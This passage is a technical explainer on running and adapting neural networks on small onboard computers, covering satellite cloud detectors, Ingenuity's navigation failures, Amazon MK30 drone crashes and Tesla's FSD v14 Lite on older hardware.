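| Corrections and the training software's running averages | – | 4.4 MB |
| Total | 35 MB | 174 MB |

Capogrosso and Magno report that computers for the smallest CubeSats often have only 16 to 64 MB of working memory. One with 64 MB could run this network but not train it. Software can discard some intermediate values and recalculate them later, but that takes time and energy.

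Compressing a model helps it fit on a small device but doesn't make it easy to train there. By pruning and rounding to 8 bits, Capogrosso and Magno cut one network's working memory on the STM32N6 microcontroller from 16.8 to 0.12 MB, while its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 96.2%. Across all their networks and datasets, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 8.6 percentage points. But 8-bit weights between −1 and 1 are about 0.008 apart, so a typical training correction of 0.001 disappears when the chip rounds the result. To train the model, the device would need a second, more precise copy of the weights.

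The cheapest solution is to train only the last layer. The earlier layers then work as usual, and the computer only has to keep the list of features f that they produce. For a yes-or-no question such as "cloudy?", the last layer calculates a probability p and corrects its weights w after each picture:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·f + b)), new w = w − η(p − y)f.

Here y is 1 for a cloudy picture and 0 for a clear one, b is another adjustable number, and η sets the size of the correction. If the network gives a clear picture a 70% probability of cloud, p − y is 0.7, so the correction lowers the network's score for similar pictures.

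Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues were the first to train a model in orbit (*Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites*, 2023). They used an existing network to summarise each small tile of a picture in 128 numbers, so they only had to train a last layer with 129 parameters. The features of all 1,305 training tiles take up about 0.7 MB, and one pass through them took a tenth of a second. The trained model found 95% of the cloudy tiles, and 97% of the tiles it flagged were cloudy. But the tiles were Sentinel-2 pictures with labels from Earth, so the experiment tested whether the onboard computer could train a model, not whether the model could adapt to a new camera.

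### Ten labels for SpIRIT

SpIRIT was the first satellite to adapt a model to pictures from its own cameras while keeping the pictures on board. In *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*, Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues (2026) started with a cloud detector of 2.5 million weights, trained on 76,800 Sentinel-2 tiles. In orbit, it labelled only 41.8% of the pictures correctly. The published scores are consistent with a set of 98 pictures, 65 of them cloudy, so labelling every picture "cloudy" would have been right 66% of the time. SpIRIT's cameras showed about 200 metres per pixel, far coarser than Sentinel-2, which may explain much of the failure.

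The team first adjusted the threshold that the ground software used to turn the model's scores into answers, which required no change on the satellite. Accuracy rose to 57.1%. However, a new threshold can't improve how the model ranks pictures, and the ranking was almost random. Given one cloudy and one clear picture, the model gave the cloudy one the higher score 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

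The SpIRIT satellite could send only about 1 MB per day, and a full picture took up 6 to 7 MB, so downloading all 128 usable pictures to label them would have taken more than two years. Instead, it sent the time, the place and the model's score for each picture. Software on the ground then looked up the cloud cover at 36 points around that place in a weather database. If the points roughly agreed, the software labelled the picture automatically, marking it as cloudy if the average cloud cover was above 20%. If they didn't, the satellite sent a thumbnail for a person to label. The software labelled 101 of the pictures, and people labelled the other 27.

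The team then chose the ten pictures on which the model and the weather data disagreed most, and sent only their labels up to the satellite. The satellite trained the model's last layer on these pictures five times. The model classified 2 of 20 test pictures correctly before this training and 19 afterwards.

This result looks better than it is, because 17 of the 20 pictures were cloudy and always answering "cloudy" would have scored 17. Weather data supplied 16 of the 20 labels, so some may be wrong. Surprisingly, the number of "cloudy" answers rose from 3 to 18, although all ten training pictures were clear, which should have made the model answer "cloudy" less often for similar pictures. Such training can raise the scores of pictures with opposite features, so the model may have learned the difference between clear and cloudy pictures, but the test had only three clear pictures, of which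 the model got two right, and that is too few to tell.

The team had planned to test the adapted model on 98 more pictures and train it again, but faults on the spacecraft ended the mission shortly after the first 20 results arrived.

### Adapting without labels

Many devices have no weather database to supply the right answer, so researchers look for ways to adapt a model from the pictures alone. One of the methods that needs the least computation updates only the normalization statistics, which are the stored average and usual spread of the values in each channel. Many networks subtract this average and divide by the spread so that later layers receive numbers in the range they were trained on.

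Suppose a channel had an average of 50 and a spread of 10 in training, and cloud produces a value of 70. Normalization turns that value into (70 − 50)/10 = 2. If the ageing camera loses a fifth of its light, cloud produces 56, which becomes 0.6 under the old statistics, and the network may fail to detect it. Updating the statistics to the new average of 40 and spread of 8 restores the normalized value to 2. The update needs no labels and no backward calculation, and a layer with 64 channels stores 128 numbers, an average and a spread for each channel.

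Problems start when pictures arrive one at a time. If a picture shows only cloud, its own average is 56, and normalization turns the cloud into 0. An empty sea would also become 0, so the network cannot tell them apart. A running average, in which each new picture counts for 10%, changes more slowly, but ten pictures of solid cloud still raise it from 40 to about 50, and cloud then becomes 0.7 instead of 2. A satellite can easily take ten such pictures during a half-hour ocean crossing. Collecting a varied batch first avoids this, but a device that takes one picture an hour would need almost three days to collect the 64 that *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* uses for each update. Software for small chips also often merges the statistics into the weights to save time, which leaves no separate statistics to update.

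Another method treats the model's own answers as labels and trains it to be more confident in them. This can help a model that is usually right. SpIRIT's detector was wrong more than half the time, so most of these updates would have reinforced its mistakes. In bad cases, the model ends up giving the same answer to every input with high confidence, and operators can no longer use low confidence to notice that something is wrong.

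Updates can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. One remedy listed in the survey by Pavel and colleagues is replay, which mixes stored older examples into the new training data. A thousand colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels take up 150 MB, which SpIRIT could have stored, but the STM32N6's on-chip memory has room for only 27 such pictures. The survey also covers adapters, which are small added layers that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. Adapters reduce the number of weights to train, but training one near the start of the network still requires many of the intermediate values from the layers after it.

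### Chips whose own noise drifts

An analog chip's noise changes with temperature, so its calculations can drift even when the images it processes stay the same. These chips are attractive for small devices because calculating with charge or light takes far less energy than switching 0s and 1s. However, charge leaks, neighbouring circuits disturb each other and signals reach a maximum. Klein points out that these defects also differ from chip to chip and accumulate during a calculation.

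On such hardware, even the order in which numbers are added can change the result. If a circuit can't hold a number above 100, then 80 + 40 − 30 gives 70, because the circuit caps 80 + 40 at 100. If it calculates 40 − 30 first, the result is 90. Rearranging a calculation to make it faster can therefore change the network's answer.

Training a network on the actual chip is slow, and the noise may change afterwards. Klein instead varies the strength of the noise during training so that the network doesn't rely on one level. He reports that this keeps performance stable when conditions change. It also avoids the main difficulty with cameras, because engineers can measure a chip's noise at different temperatures in a laboratory, without labelled pictures from the field.

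Analog chips in a data centre would have the same defects, but air conditioning keeps the temperature there nearly constant. SpIRIT's board would have warmed by more than 40 °C each time it started running.

### Updates from the ground

An engineer who runs a model on a server can look at the pictures it gets wrong, retrain it, run the new version beside the old one and switch back if it does worse. Most of this also works for a remote device with a good connection. A phone on Wi-Fi can download a 10 MB model in seconds. The SpIRIT satellite could receive only about 100 KB per day, so the models in this section would take much longer to upload.

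| Model | Size | Upload time at 100 KB per day |
|---|---|---|
| D-Orbit's small flood network | 0.54 MB | 5 days |
| Φ-sat-1's cloud detector | 2.1 MB | 21 days |
| SpIRIT's cloud detector, 32-bit weights | 10 MB | 100 days |
| U-Net for flood maps | 15 MB | 150 days |

Newer satellites have faster links. Φsat-2, which ESA launched in August 2024, carries six AI applications that engineers can replace from the ground. eoPortal's *PhiSat-1 & -2 Nanosatellite Mission* describes a plan for the satellite to send down raw pictures and receive models that developers have retrained on them. Simulations suggested that two months would yield enough pictures for several of the applications. Novi Space, which runs AI on its own satellites, told SmallSat News (2026) that it can retrain and replace a model in less than 24 hours.

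A faster link also makes it easier to find out that a model needs replacing. ESA first intended Φsat-2 to send down mainly the results of its applications. The team changed this plan during the first months in orbit, and according to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images*, developers now also get images from an earlier stage of processing. A developer who received only the results would see a map without ships and not know whether the sea was empty or the model had missed them.

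A bad update is more dangerous on a satellite than on a server, because nobody can go and restart the computer. On Φsat-2, the AI applications use a separate area of memory from the software that flies the satellite, so if a new model crashes, the satellite can still point its antenna at Earth and receive the old model again.

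## Two aircraft that misjudged the ground: a Mars helicopter and a delivery drone

A bad software update can also bring down an aircraft that engineers can easily reach. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones switched off their motors more than 50 metres above a test range in Oregon, after an update made their height readings unreliable. Eleven months earlier, NASA's helicopter Ingenuity ended its mission on Mars with a hard landing, probably because its navigation system could not estimate its sideways speed accurately. Both aircraft were light and had few independent ways to check estimates of height or speed.

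Sensors and conventional navigation software failed in these cases. Ingenuity's software followed rules that engineers had written, and US investigators have not said that Amazon's height software used a neural network. The cases still matter for onboard AI because a network that steers an aircraft also relies on estimates of height and speed, and even a perfect network can make the wrong decision if the height is wrong by 60 metres.

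### How Ingenuity measured its motion

Ingenuity weighed 1.8 kg and flew in air 1–2% as dense as Earth's. Mars has no GPS and no strong magnetic field, and radio signals take too long to reach Earth for anyone there to steer it, so the helicopter had to navigate by itself. *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter* (Grip, Lam and colleagues) describes how it did this with small sensors made mostly for phones and light drones.

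The helicopter's motion sensors measured acceleration and rotation. Software added up the accelerations to get the speed, and the speeds to get the position, but this also added up the errors. If the estimated tilt is wrong by 1 degree, the software counts a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration, which on Mars is 3.7 × sin 1°, or about 0.065 m/s². The error in the estimated speed is then less than 0.1 m/s after one second, but about 0.8 m/s after 12 seconds, which is more than the 0.5 m/s of sideways speed the landing gear was built for.

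A camera that pointed straight down kept these errors small. It took 30 grey pictures a second, each 640 × 480 pixels, and the software used them as follows:

1. Pick up to 252 points with strong contrast, such as the edges of pebbles, in one picture.
2. Calculate where each point lies on the ground, assuming that the ground is flat and has a known slope.
3. Use the motion sensors to predict where these points should appear in the next pictures.
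4. Find the points in those pictures, and use the differences from the prediction to correct the estimated position, speed and tilt.

If a pebble 10 metres below a level helicopter appears to shift by 1 degree in a tenth of a second, the helicopter is moving at about 1.7 m/s. If the pebble lies on a rise and is only 8 metres below, the true speed is 1.4 m/s. The method therefore needs flat ground with plenty of detail.

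| Estimate | Main source in flight | Other source |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Laser rangefinder | Motion sensors, for a short time |
| Sideways speed | Camera | Motion sensors, for a short time |
| Tilt | Motion sensors | Camera, while the helicopter is moving |

The navigation software ran on a Snapdragon 801, a phone processor with four cores. One core processed the pictures and another combined them with the other measurements. A separate flight computer adjusted the rotor blades 500 times a second and had a spare that could take over at once, but the navigation computer had no spare. If 50 navigation messages in a row failed to arrive, which took a tenth of a second, the flight computer switched to the motion sensors and rangefinder and landed the helicopter immediately. This protected the helicopter if the navigation computer stopped, but not if it kept sending wrong numbers.

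### Flight 6: the right pictures at the wrong time

On 22 May 2021, Ingenuity flew 10 metres above the ground at 4 m/s. Before the mission, most flights had been planned at half that height and speed. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains that a glitch about 54 seconds into the flight caused the loss of one picture. At 30 pictures a second, that would hardly have mattered by itself, but every later picture then arrived with the wrong time attached.

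The software needs the correct time of each picture to predict what the camera should have seen. NASA does not give the size of the timing error, but suppose it was a thirtieth of a second while the helicopter was tilting at 30 degrees per second. The predicted view would then be wrong by 1 degree, which at a height of 10 metres shifts the middle of the picture by 17 centimetres on the ground. The software would attribute this difference to its own estimates and change values that had been right. The control system would then tilt the helicopter, and that movement would lead to more wrong corrections. Ingenuity swung back and forth, at times by more than 20 degrees, but landed safely within about 5 metres of its target.

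Grip gives two main reasons why Ingenuity survived. First, engineers had designed the control system with a large stability margin, meaning it could tolerate considerable errors, including errors in timing, before the swings grew out of control. Timing matters because a correction that arrives half a swing late pushes the helicopter further in the direction it is already going. Ingenuity's fastest control loop responded to about three swings a second, so half a swing lasted about 0.17 seconds. Second, the motors, rotors and battery had enough reserve to keep up with the violent corrections.

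The other reason is that the software stopped using the camera just before landing. In Grip and colleagues' design, it used neither the camera nor the rangefinder below about 1 metre, because dust kicked up by the rotors might distort their readings. At the planned descent speed of 1 m/s, the software relied on the motion sensors alone for only about a second, too short for a large error to build up. Once it stopped using the mistimed pictures, the helicopter levelled out and touched down at the intended speed.

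### Flight 72: too little to track

Engineers designed Ingenuity for up to five flights in 30 days over flat, pebbly ground. It made 72 flights in almost three years and eventually reached an area of steep sand ripples with few visible features. According to SpaceNews, the navigation system was already starting to have trouble on Flight 70. On Flight 71 it triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter hit the ground at a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times the design limit, but the team saw no damage.

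Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to find out where the helicopter had landed. JPL, the NASA laboratory that built Ingenuity, reports in *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) that the helicopter climbed to 12 metres and began its descent 19 seconds into the flight. About a second later, the navigation system could not find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

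On Flight 6, the helicopter's motion sensors could make up for one second without the camera, but on Flight 72 the gap lasted about 12 seconds. If the helicopter had relied only on these sensors for all 12 seconds, a tilt error of 1 degree would have been enough to exceed the landing limit. The camera may still have tracked a few points, so this calculation only shows how quickly such an error can grow.

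The stability margin could not help either, because it protects against growing swings, and a helicopter can fly smoothly with a wrong speed estimate. If the software estimates that the helicopter is stationary when it is drifting at 2 m/s, the control system will not correct the drift. Ingenuity had no other sensor that could reveal the drift, since its rangefinder measured only the distance to the ground.

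JPL thinks the helicopter most likely hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways and tipped sharply, which bent the spinning blades until all four snapped. Grip told reporters that the root cause was poor navigation over "visually bland terrain", possibly combined with steep slopes. The slopes may have mattered because the software also discarded points that did not fit its assumption of flat ground, which would have left even fewer on the ripples. According to SpaceNews, the blades could instead have broken just before touchdown, weakened by wear or by hidden damage from Flight 71.

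Before the mission, the team simulated 247 flights with random changes in wind, terrain, ground texture and sensor errors, and all of them landed well within the limits. The simulations included rougher ground than the team expected, but the plan was to take off and land in a small area that people had already inspected. Ingenuity's later flights took it far outside those conditions. This is much like distribution shift in a trained model, although Ingenuity's navigation software hadn't learned from examples.

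### The MK30 crashes in Oregon

Amazon's MK30 is a six-propeller drone that weighs just under 36 kg empty. It takes off vertically, flies forward like an aeroplane and drops packages from a height of about 4 metres. On 16 December 2024, two of them crashed within four minutes of each other at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a report by Bloomberg, reconstructs the crashes from documents of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

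The first drone had dropped a test package and returned to its landing pad. When it was still 66 metres up, its software registered a landing and cut power to all six propellers. The same happened to the second drone at 56 metres. Without air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes less than four seconds and ends at about 130 km/h.

Both drones estimated their height with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. According to the Bloomberg report, the NTSB said that a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, and the drones had been flying in light rain. The agency later said the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down" (DroneDJ, 2025).

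The role of the rain is uncertain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The NTSB record copied on RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* lists conditions suitable for flying by sight, which do not rule out light rain. The record gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to a loss of engine power, and does not mention rain. The sources agree that the height reading was wrong and that the update played a role, but not on what disrupted the lidar.

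### The removed landing switches

The older MK27 also had two metal prongs under the drone, called squat switches, that were pushed in when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the software accepted a landing only if at least two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, detected it. Under that rule, a false lidar reading could not have stopped the propellers while both switches were extended.

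Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. The reason is not public, but one source suggested it may be the change in how the drones deliver packages. The MK27 could land in a customer's garden, whereas the MK30 stays in the air and drops the package. Engineers also often remove parts to save weight and money.

Amazon rejects the suggestion that the switches would have prevented the crashes. Its spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than the MK27 and met the requirements of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

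Whether a backup helps depends on whether it can fail for the same reason as the main sensor. Suppose each of three sensors gives a false landing signal with a small probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong at once is about

3p².

If p is 1 in 1,000, this is 3 in a million. But if one in ten of these failures affects all three sensors at once, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times as high. The Oregon crashes, in which two drones with the same update failed in the same way within minutes of each other, had a shared cause. A second lidar with the same software would probably have given the same wrong reading. The switches were a more independent check because rain cannot push in a metal prong, although mud or ice could jam both switches, which would then outvote a correct lidar.

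Some checks need no extra part. Ingenuity had no landing switches either, so its software used the motion sensors to detect a landing, which added no weight. Grip and colleagues describe how the software began to look for a landing only when it estimated that the legs were half a metre above the ground. It then stopped the flight only if the helicopter could no longer keep moving down as commanded. A helicopter still descending freely should not pass this test, even if its height estimate is wrong.

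Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025 to change the software. It told GeekWire that the Oregon crashes were "not the primary reason". The company had also found that desert dust around Phoenix could disturb the height readings in rare cases. In March the FAA approved the changes, and Amazon said the drone now used several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. Kudrna declined to explain how this worked, so outsiders cannot judge how independent the inputs are.

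### Later crashes in Texas and Michigan

Since then, MK30s have hit obstacles several times. In October 2025, two of them hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other, and in November one rising from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable. That drone then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone uses cameras and other sensors to look for a clear spot.

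In February 2026, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Ryan reports in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* that a resident filmed it moving slowly towards the building before pieces fell off. According to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026), Amazon said the drone was flying vertically when it struck. Nobody was hurt. Amazon said it was investigating, but neither report gives a cause.

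On 20 November 2026, another MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo to a house in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and hit a thin fibre-optic cable on its way up. It lost a propeller, fell onto a neighbour's garage and got caught in power lines. Again, no one was injured. The FAA opened an investigation, but its preliminary report does not give a cause (Infobae, *Un dron de Amazon chocó contra un garaje durante una entrega*, 2026). Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* reported that the NTSB was collecting information and had not decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* says both agencies are investigating.

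The cable might have been missing from a map, the drone's sensors might have missed it, or something else might have gone wrong. In WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link helps coordinate drone traffic, said that some low-altitude locations are not mapped well enough. He suggested "more detection on the aircraft itself" as a remedy. This is his opinion as someone in the industry, not a finding about this crash.

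The collisions differ from the Oregon crashes, in which the motors stopped in clear air, so they do not show that Amazon's changes to the height software failed. Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 deliveries a day and have made hundreds of thousands in 2026. Crashes are therefore rare per delivery, but there is no complete public list of incidents, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

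### How much the small computer explains

Ingenuity's small processor probably influenced how it navigated. Many navigation programs also map their surroundings by estimating the position of every point they track. The Robot Report explains that Ingenuity had limited computing power and no need for such a map, so its software assumed the ground was flat. With that assumption, the software tracked only 21 numbers, including the helicopter's position, speed and tilt, and used a table of 21 × 21, or 441, entries to record how the errors in each pair were related. Estimating three coordinates for each of 252 points as well would have required a full table of slightly more than 600,000 entries, updated many times a second.

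But the phone chip did not force Ingenuity's team to assume flat ground. *Extended Navigation Capabilities for a Future Mars Science Helicopter Concept* (2020) describes a method for unknown terrain that ran in real time during test flights on a single core of the Snapdragon 820, the successor to Ingenuity's processor. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) presents another method, which does not assume flat ground. Ingenuity's team had chosen the simpler flat-ground method partly because it was highly reliable in tests and good enough for a few flights over flat ground.

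A faster processor would not have made up for the lack of features on Flight 72, because these newer methods also need something in the picture to track. Another sensor might have helped more. JPL has studied adding a sun sensor and a second, forward-looking camera to a future helicopter, and the second camera might see rocks beyond a patch of bare sand. But extra parts add weight. In the worst conditions the engineers planned for, Ingenuity's rotors could lift 1.3 times its weight, and another 100 grams would have cut this to about 1.23.

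Ingenuity's project manager, Teddy Tzanetos, said the helicopter had to be affordable but needed a lot of computing power, so it became the first mission to use ordinary phone processors in deep space. Its computers, battery and sensors still worked after the crash, almost four years after it landed on Mars.

Nothing in the published findings suggests that a slow or overloaded computer contributed to the MK30 crashes in Oregon. It takes almost no computation to read two switches and take a vote, or to check whether a drone that was 66 metres up a moment ago can already be on the ground. Weight, cost and the change to dropping packages are more plausible reasons for removing the switches, but Amazon has not confirmed any of them.

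## Tesla's driving model on an older car computer

Tesla's cars let us examine the computer's role more closely than Ingenuity or the MK30 do, because Tesla makes its current driving system for two generations of hardware. The system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Since 2024 a single neural network has turned camera pictures directly into steering and speed, as Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) explain in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*.

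Tesla installed the older computer, Hardware 3, from early 2019 to early 2023, and has used Hardware 4 since then. Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) estimates that 3.5 million cars, or 40% of all Teslas on the road, have Hardware 3. It can't run the full current network, version 14, so these cars get a smaller one called v14 Lite.

### Memory, bandwidth and cameras

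Each computer has two identical processors. Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues designed Hardware 3 and presented it at a chip conference in 2019. Hardware 3 had to fit into cars already on the road and be cheap enough for Tesla to include the second processor as a backup. Patel and Kostovic (2023) describe its successor in *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*.

| | Hardware 3 | Hardware 4 |
|---|---|---|
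| Memory per processor | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per processor | 68 GB/s | 224 or 448 GB/s (sources differ) |
| Neural-network operations per second, per processor | 74 trillion | 122 trillion |
| Front camera resolution | 1.2 megapixels | 5 megapixels |
| Power | under 100 W (design goal) | 160 W (rating on the housing) |

Patel and Kostovic give the lower bandwidth figure for Hardware 4. Zhou's *Does the second-generation FSD also suffer from compute anxiety?* reports 16 memory chips with a total of 896 GB/s for the two processors, which gives the higher figure of 448 GB/s each. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that Hardware 3 has an eighth of Hardware 4's bandwidth and, another time, about 15% of its "effective" bandwidth. Hardware 3's 68 GB/s is about 15% of 448 GB/s, so the higher figure is probably more accurate.

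The newer computer isn't better protected in every way. Tesla North's *Tesla Model Y Hardware 4 Get First Teardown* (2023) says it uses cheaper memory without error correction.

### Why bandwidth limits the size of the network

Because a processor usually has to read a network's weights from memory on every run, the largest network it can run is

size in bytes = bandwidth / (runs per second × readings per run).

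Notes on a 2025 talk by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, published as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, mention seven cameras that each take 36 pictures a second. If the network runs once for each set of pictures and every weight takes up one byte, these are the limits:

| | Hardware 3 (68 GB/s) | Hardware 4 (448 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights read once per run | 1.9 billion | 12.4 billion |
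| Weights read ten times per run | 190 million | 1.2 billion |

The real limits are lower because the network's intermediate results and the car's other software use the same memory. The second row applies to networks that produce their output piece by piece, as many robot models do. Musk mentioned this type, the autoregressive transformer, when he called memory bandwidth the "choke point".

More memory alone wouldn't help much. A network with 6 billion one-byte weights would fit into Hardware 3's 8 GB, but the processor could run it only 11 times a second. At 100 km/h, the car would travel 2.5 metres between updates, compared with less than 0.8 metres at 36 updates a second. For v14 Lite, Tesla chose a smaller network that the processor can run more often.

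Hardware 3's memory bandwidth looked sufficient in 2019 because Tesla built the computer for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across a picture, so the processor can read a weight once and use it thousands of times. Each processor also has 64 MB of fast on-chip memory, which reduces traffic to the main memory. The processor can do about 1,080 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from main memory. Each use of a one-byte weight takes two operations, so the processor has to use each weight about 540 times per read to stay busy. If a network reuses its weights less often, the processor sits idle while it waits for data.

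Tesla's changes in Hardware 4 fit this explanation. Arithmetic speed rose by a factor of only 1.7, but bandwidth rose by a factor of at least 3.3. Patel and Kostovic take this as a sign that Tesla had trouble keeping Hardware 3's processors fully occupied.

### How Tesla changed its position on Hardware 3

Tesla told buyers in 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and it made the same promise for cars with Hardware 3 from 2019, Electrek reports. Some buyers paid up to $15,000 for the software. At a 2019 investor event, Tesla indicated that the computer's memory bandwidth of 68 GB/s was enough but could be better, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s New HW3 Self-Driving Computer* (2019).

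For several years, smaller networks seemed to solve the problem. In 2024 Elluswamy said that version 12.5 performed about as well on Hardware 3 as on Hardware 4, although the older computer ran a smaller model (reported by Teslarati). His claim is evidence against a simple link between a smaller computer and worse driving, but Tesla gave no measurements for outsiders to check it.

In October 2024 Musk said there was "some chance" that Hardware 3 would not be safe enough for unsupervised driving. He promised affected buyers a free new computer and said the cameras were good enough. In January 2025 he said Tesla would have to replace the computers of customers who had bought FSD. In October 2025 the chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said the company had not completely given up on the old computers.

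On 22 April 2026, Musk told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD", according to the transcript in Alvarez's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026). He gave memory bandwidth as the main reason and said the cameras would need replacing too. Tesla has customers to compensate, so it had little reason to exaggerate the weakness. Still, Musk was describing a limit on the software Tesla wants to run, and he didn't present a test in which Hardware 3 cars drove worse.

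### What v14 Lite can and can't do

Tesla released v14 Lite to a first group of customers in late June 2026 and more widely on 21 July. According to EVwire, Elluswamy said that it distils the driving behaviour of the Hardware 4 network into a form that suits the older computer and its cameras. Teslarati's *Tesla's two defunct flagship models are getting a big upgrade* (2026) cites early descriptions of a network about 15% as large as the original. One would expect this size if both networks run equally often and bandwidth limits both, but someone may have confused the size estimate with Musk's 15% bandwidth figure.

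In the DINOv3 family, a student with an eighth of its teacher's weights was nearly as robust, but it received the same kind of pictures as the teacher. V14 Lite gets lower-resolution pictures. If the teacher brakes for a distant object that is too small for the old cameras to show, the student can't learn why.

The two versions offer similar features. Tesla's notes for v14 Lite list parking, reversing, starting from a parked position, a choice of where to stop at the destination, and speed profiles available throughout the trip. According to techAU, the first release lacked the fastest profile, "Mad Max". More importantly, Tesla plans unsupervised driving only for Hardware 4 and later.

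It is harder to say how the safety margins of v14 Lite and the full version 14 differ. Tesla says v14 Lite better handles merges, pedestrians, traffic lights and cars that cut in, and makes fewer unnecessary slowdowns. Elluswamy also said safety had improved significantly. These statements compare v14 Lite with version 12.6, which the same cars had used for more than a year, so they don't show how much worse it is than the full version. Some drivers report large gains over the old software, and others describe hesitation or braking for no visible reason.

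The gap may soon widen. Tesla plans a much larger network for version 15, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), and Musk has said it will run on Hardware 4.

### Reports of overheating

Within two weeks of the wide release, some owners reported that v14 Lite was overheating their cars' computers. Four of them contacted Electrek, which published *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* (2026). When the computer's board exceeds 90 °C, the car registers a fault, tells the driver to take over and blocks FSD until the board has cooled. Several owners measured 96 °C, and Stumpf mentions readings of up to 102 °C in *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers to Overheat*. A few owners said they needed a new computer.

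A computer near its capacity is more exposed to heat for two reasons. The first is that more calculations and memory traffic use more power, and all of that power becomes heat. In a steady state,

board temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance,

where thermal resistance is the rise in temperature per watt. Suppose the coolant is at 45 °C, the computer draws 80 watts and each watt adds half a degree. The board reaches 85 °C. If a heavier network raises the power to 92 watts, the board reaches 91 °C and FSD switches off.

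The other reason is that a busy computer has little time to spare. At 36 pictures a second, it has 28 milliseconds to process each set. If a network needs 25 milliseconds and heat slows the chip by a fifth, the calculation takes 31 milliseconds and the computer falls behind. A network that needs only 10 milliseconds would take 12.5, which would still be fast enough.

The second processor gives little protection against poor cooling. Although Musk said of Hardware 3 in 2019 that "any part of this could fail, and the car will keep driving" (VentureBeat), the two processors share a board and a cooling system, so poor cooling can affect both at once. Similarly, one software update affected both of Amazon's drones in Oregon.

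It is unclear whether v14 Lite caused the overheating. In the example above, the board would also reach 91 °C with the old, lighter network if the coolant were at 51 °C. Electrek notes that the same fault appeared years before v14 Lite and that mechanics usually trace it to low coolant, trapped air or a clogged radiator. Many Hardware 3 cars are old enough to have such problems. Stumpf calls the reports anecdotes and says many other owners had no trouble. A few failures among millions of cars would be normal in any two-week period, and owners are more likely to notice and report them just after an update.

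Newer Tesla computers fail too. Notebookcheck's *Tesla HW4 computers are failing just as FSD 13 is rolling out* describes early failures in new cars. Washington reported an earlier case of overheating for Torque News, in which Tesla replaced a 2023 Model 3's computer three times and most of its cooling system before blaming the software.

Tesla didn't answer Stumpf's request for comment, and there appears to be no public recall or regulator's finding about v14 Lite and overheating. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the reports in its database of AI incidents. However, the summary in that entry, *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures* (2026), is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its official view.

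Tesla's investigation before an earlier recall shows how it could test v14 Lite's effect on computer temperatures. In December 2021, its engineers noticed during a hot endurance test that a different computer, the one behind the centre screen, was slowing down to prevent heat damage. Tesla's *Chronology of Defect Determination* (2022) describes how they took failed units apart, tested different configurations in the heat and used temperature readings from customers' cars to estimate how many were affected. Four months later, Tesla decided on a recall. For v14 Lite, the company could compare temperatures in the same cars before and after the update, on days with similar weather and with FSD running both times.

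### What else differs between the cars

In August 2026 two drivers posted videos in which v14 Lite failed to stop for objects on the road. Williams, in *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees And Logs*, describes one car that approached a fallen tree at night and did not slow down until the driver braked. The driver tried the same spot three more times with the same result. The other car drove over a large log at 32 mph (about 50 km/h).

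The car failed at the tree repeatedly, so a random glitch is unlikely, but the cause is unclear. The older car may have missed the tree because of its cameras, because its smaller network had learned less about fallen trees, or because version 14 handles them badly on any computer. The newer cameras record about four times as many pixels, so with the same field of view, a log 10 pixels wide in an old picture would be 20 pixels wide in a new one. A test of a Hardware 4 car at the same spot in the same light would help check whether version 14 has the problem on any computer, but nobody has published one.

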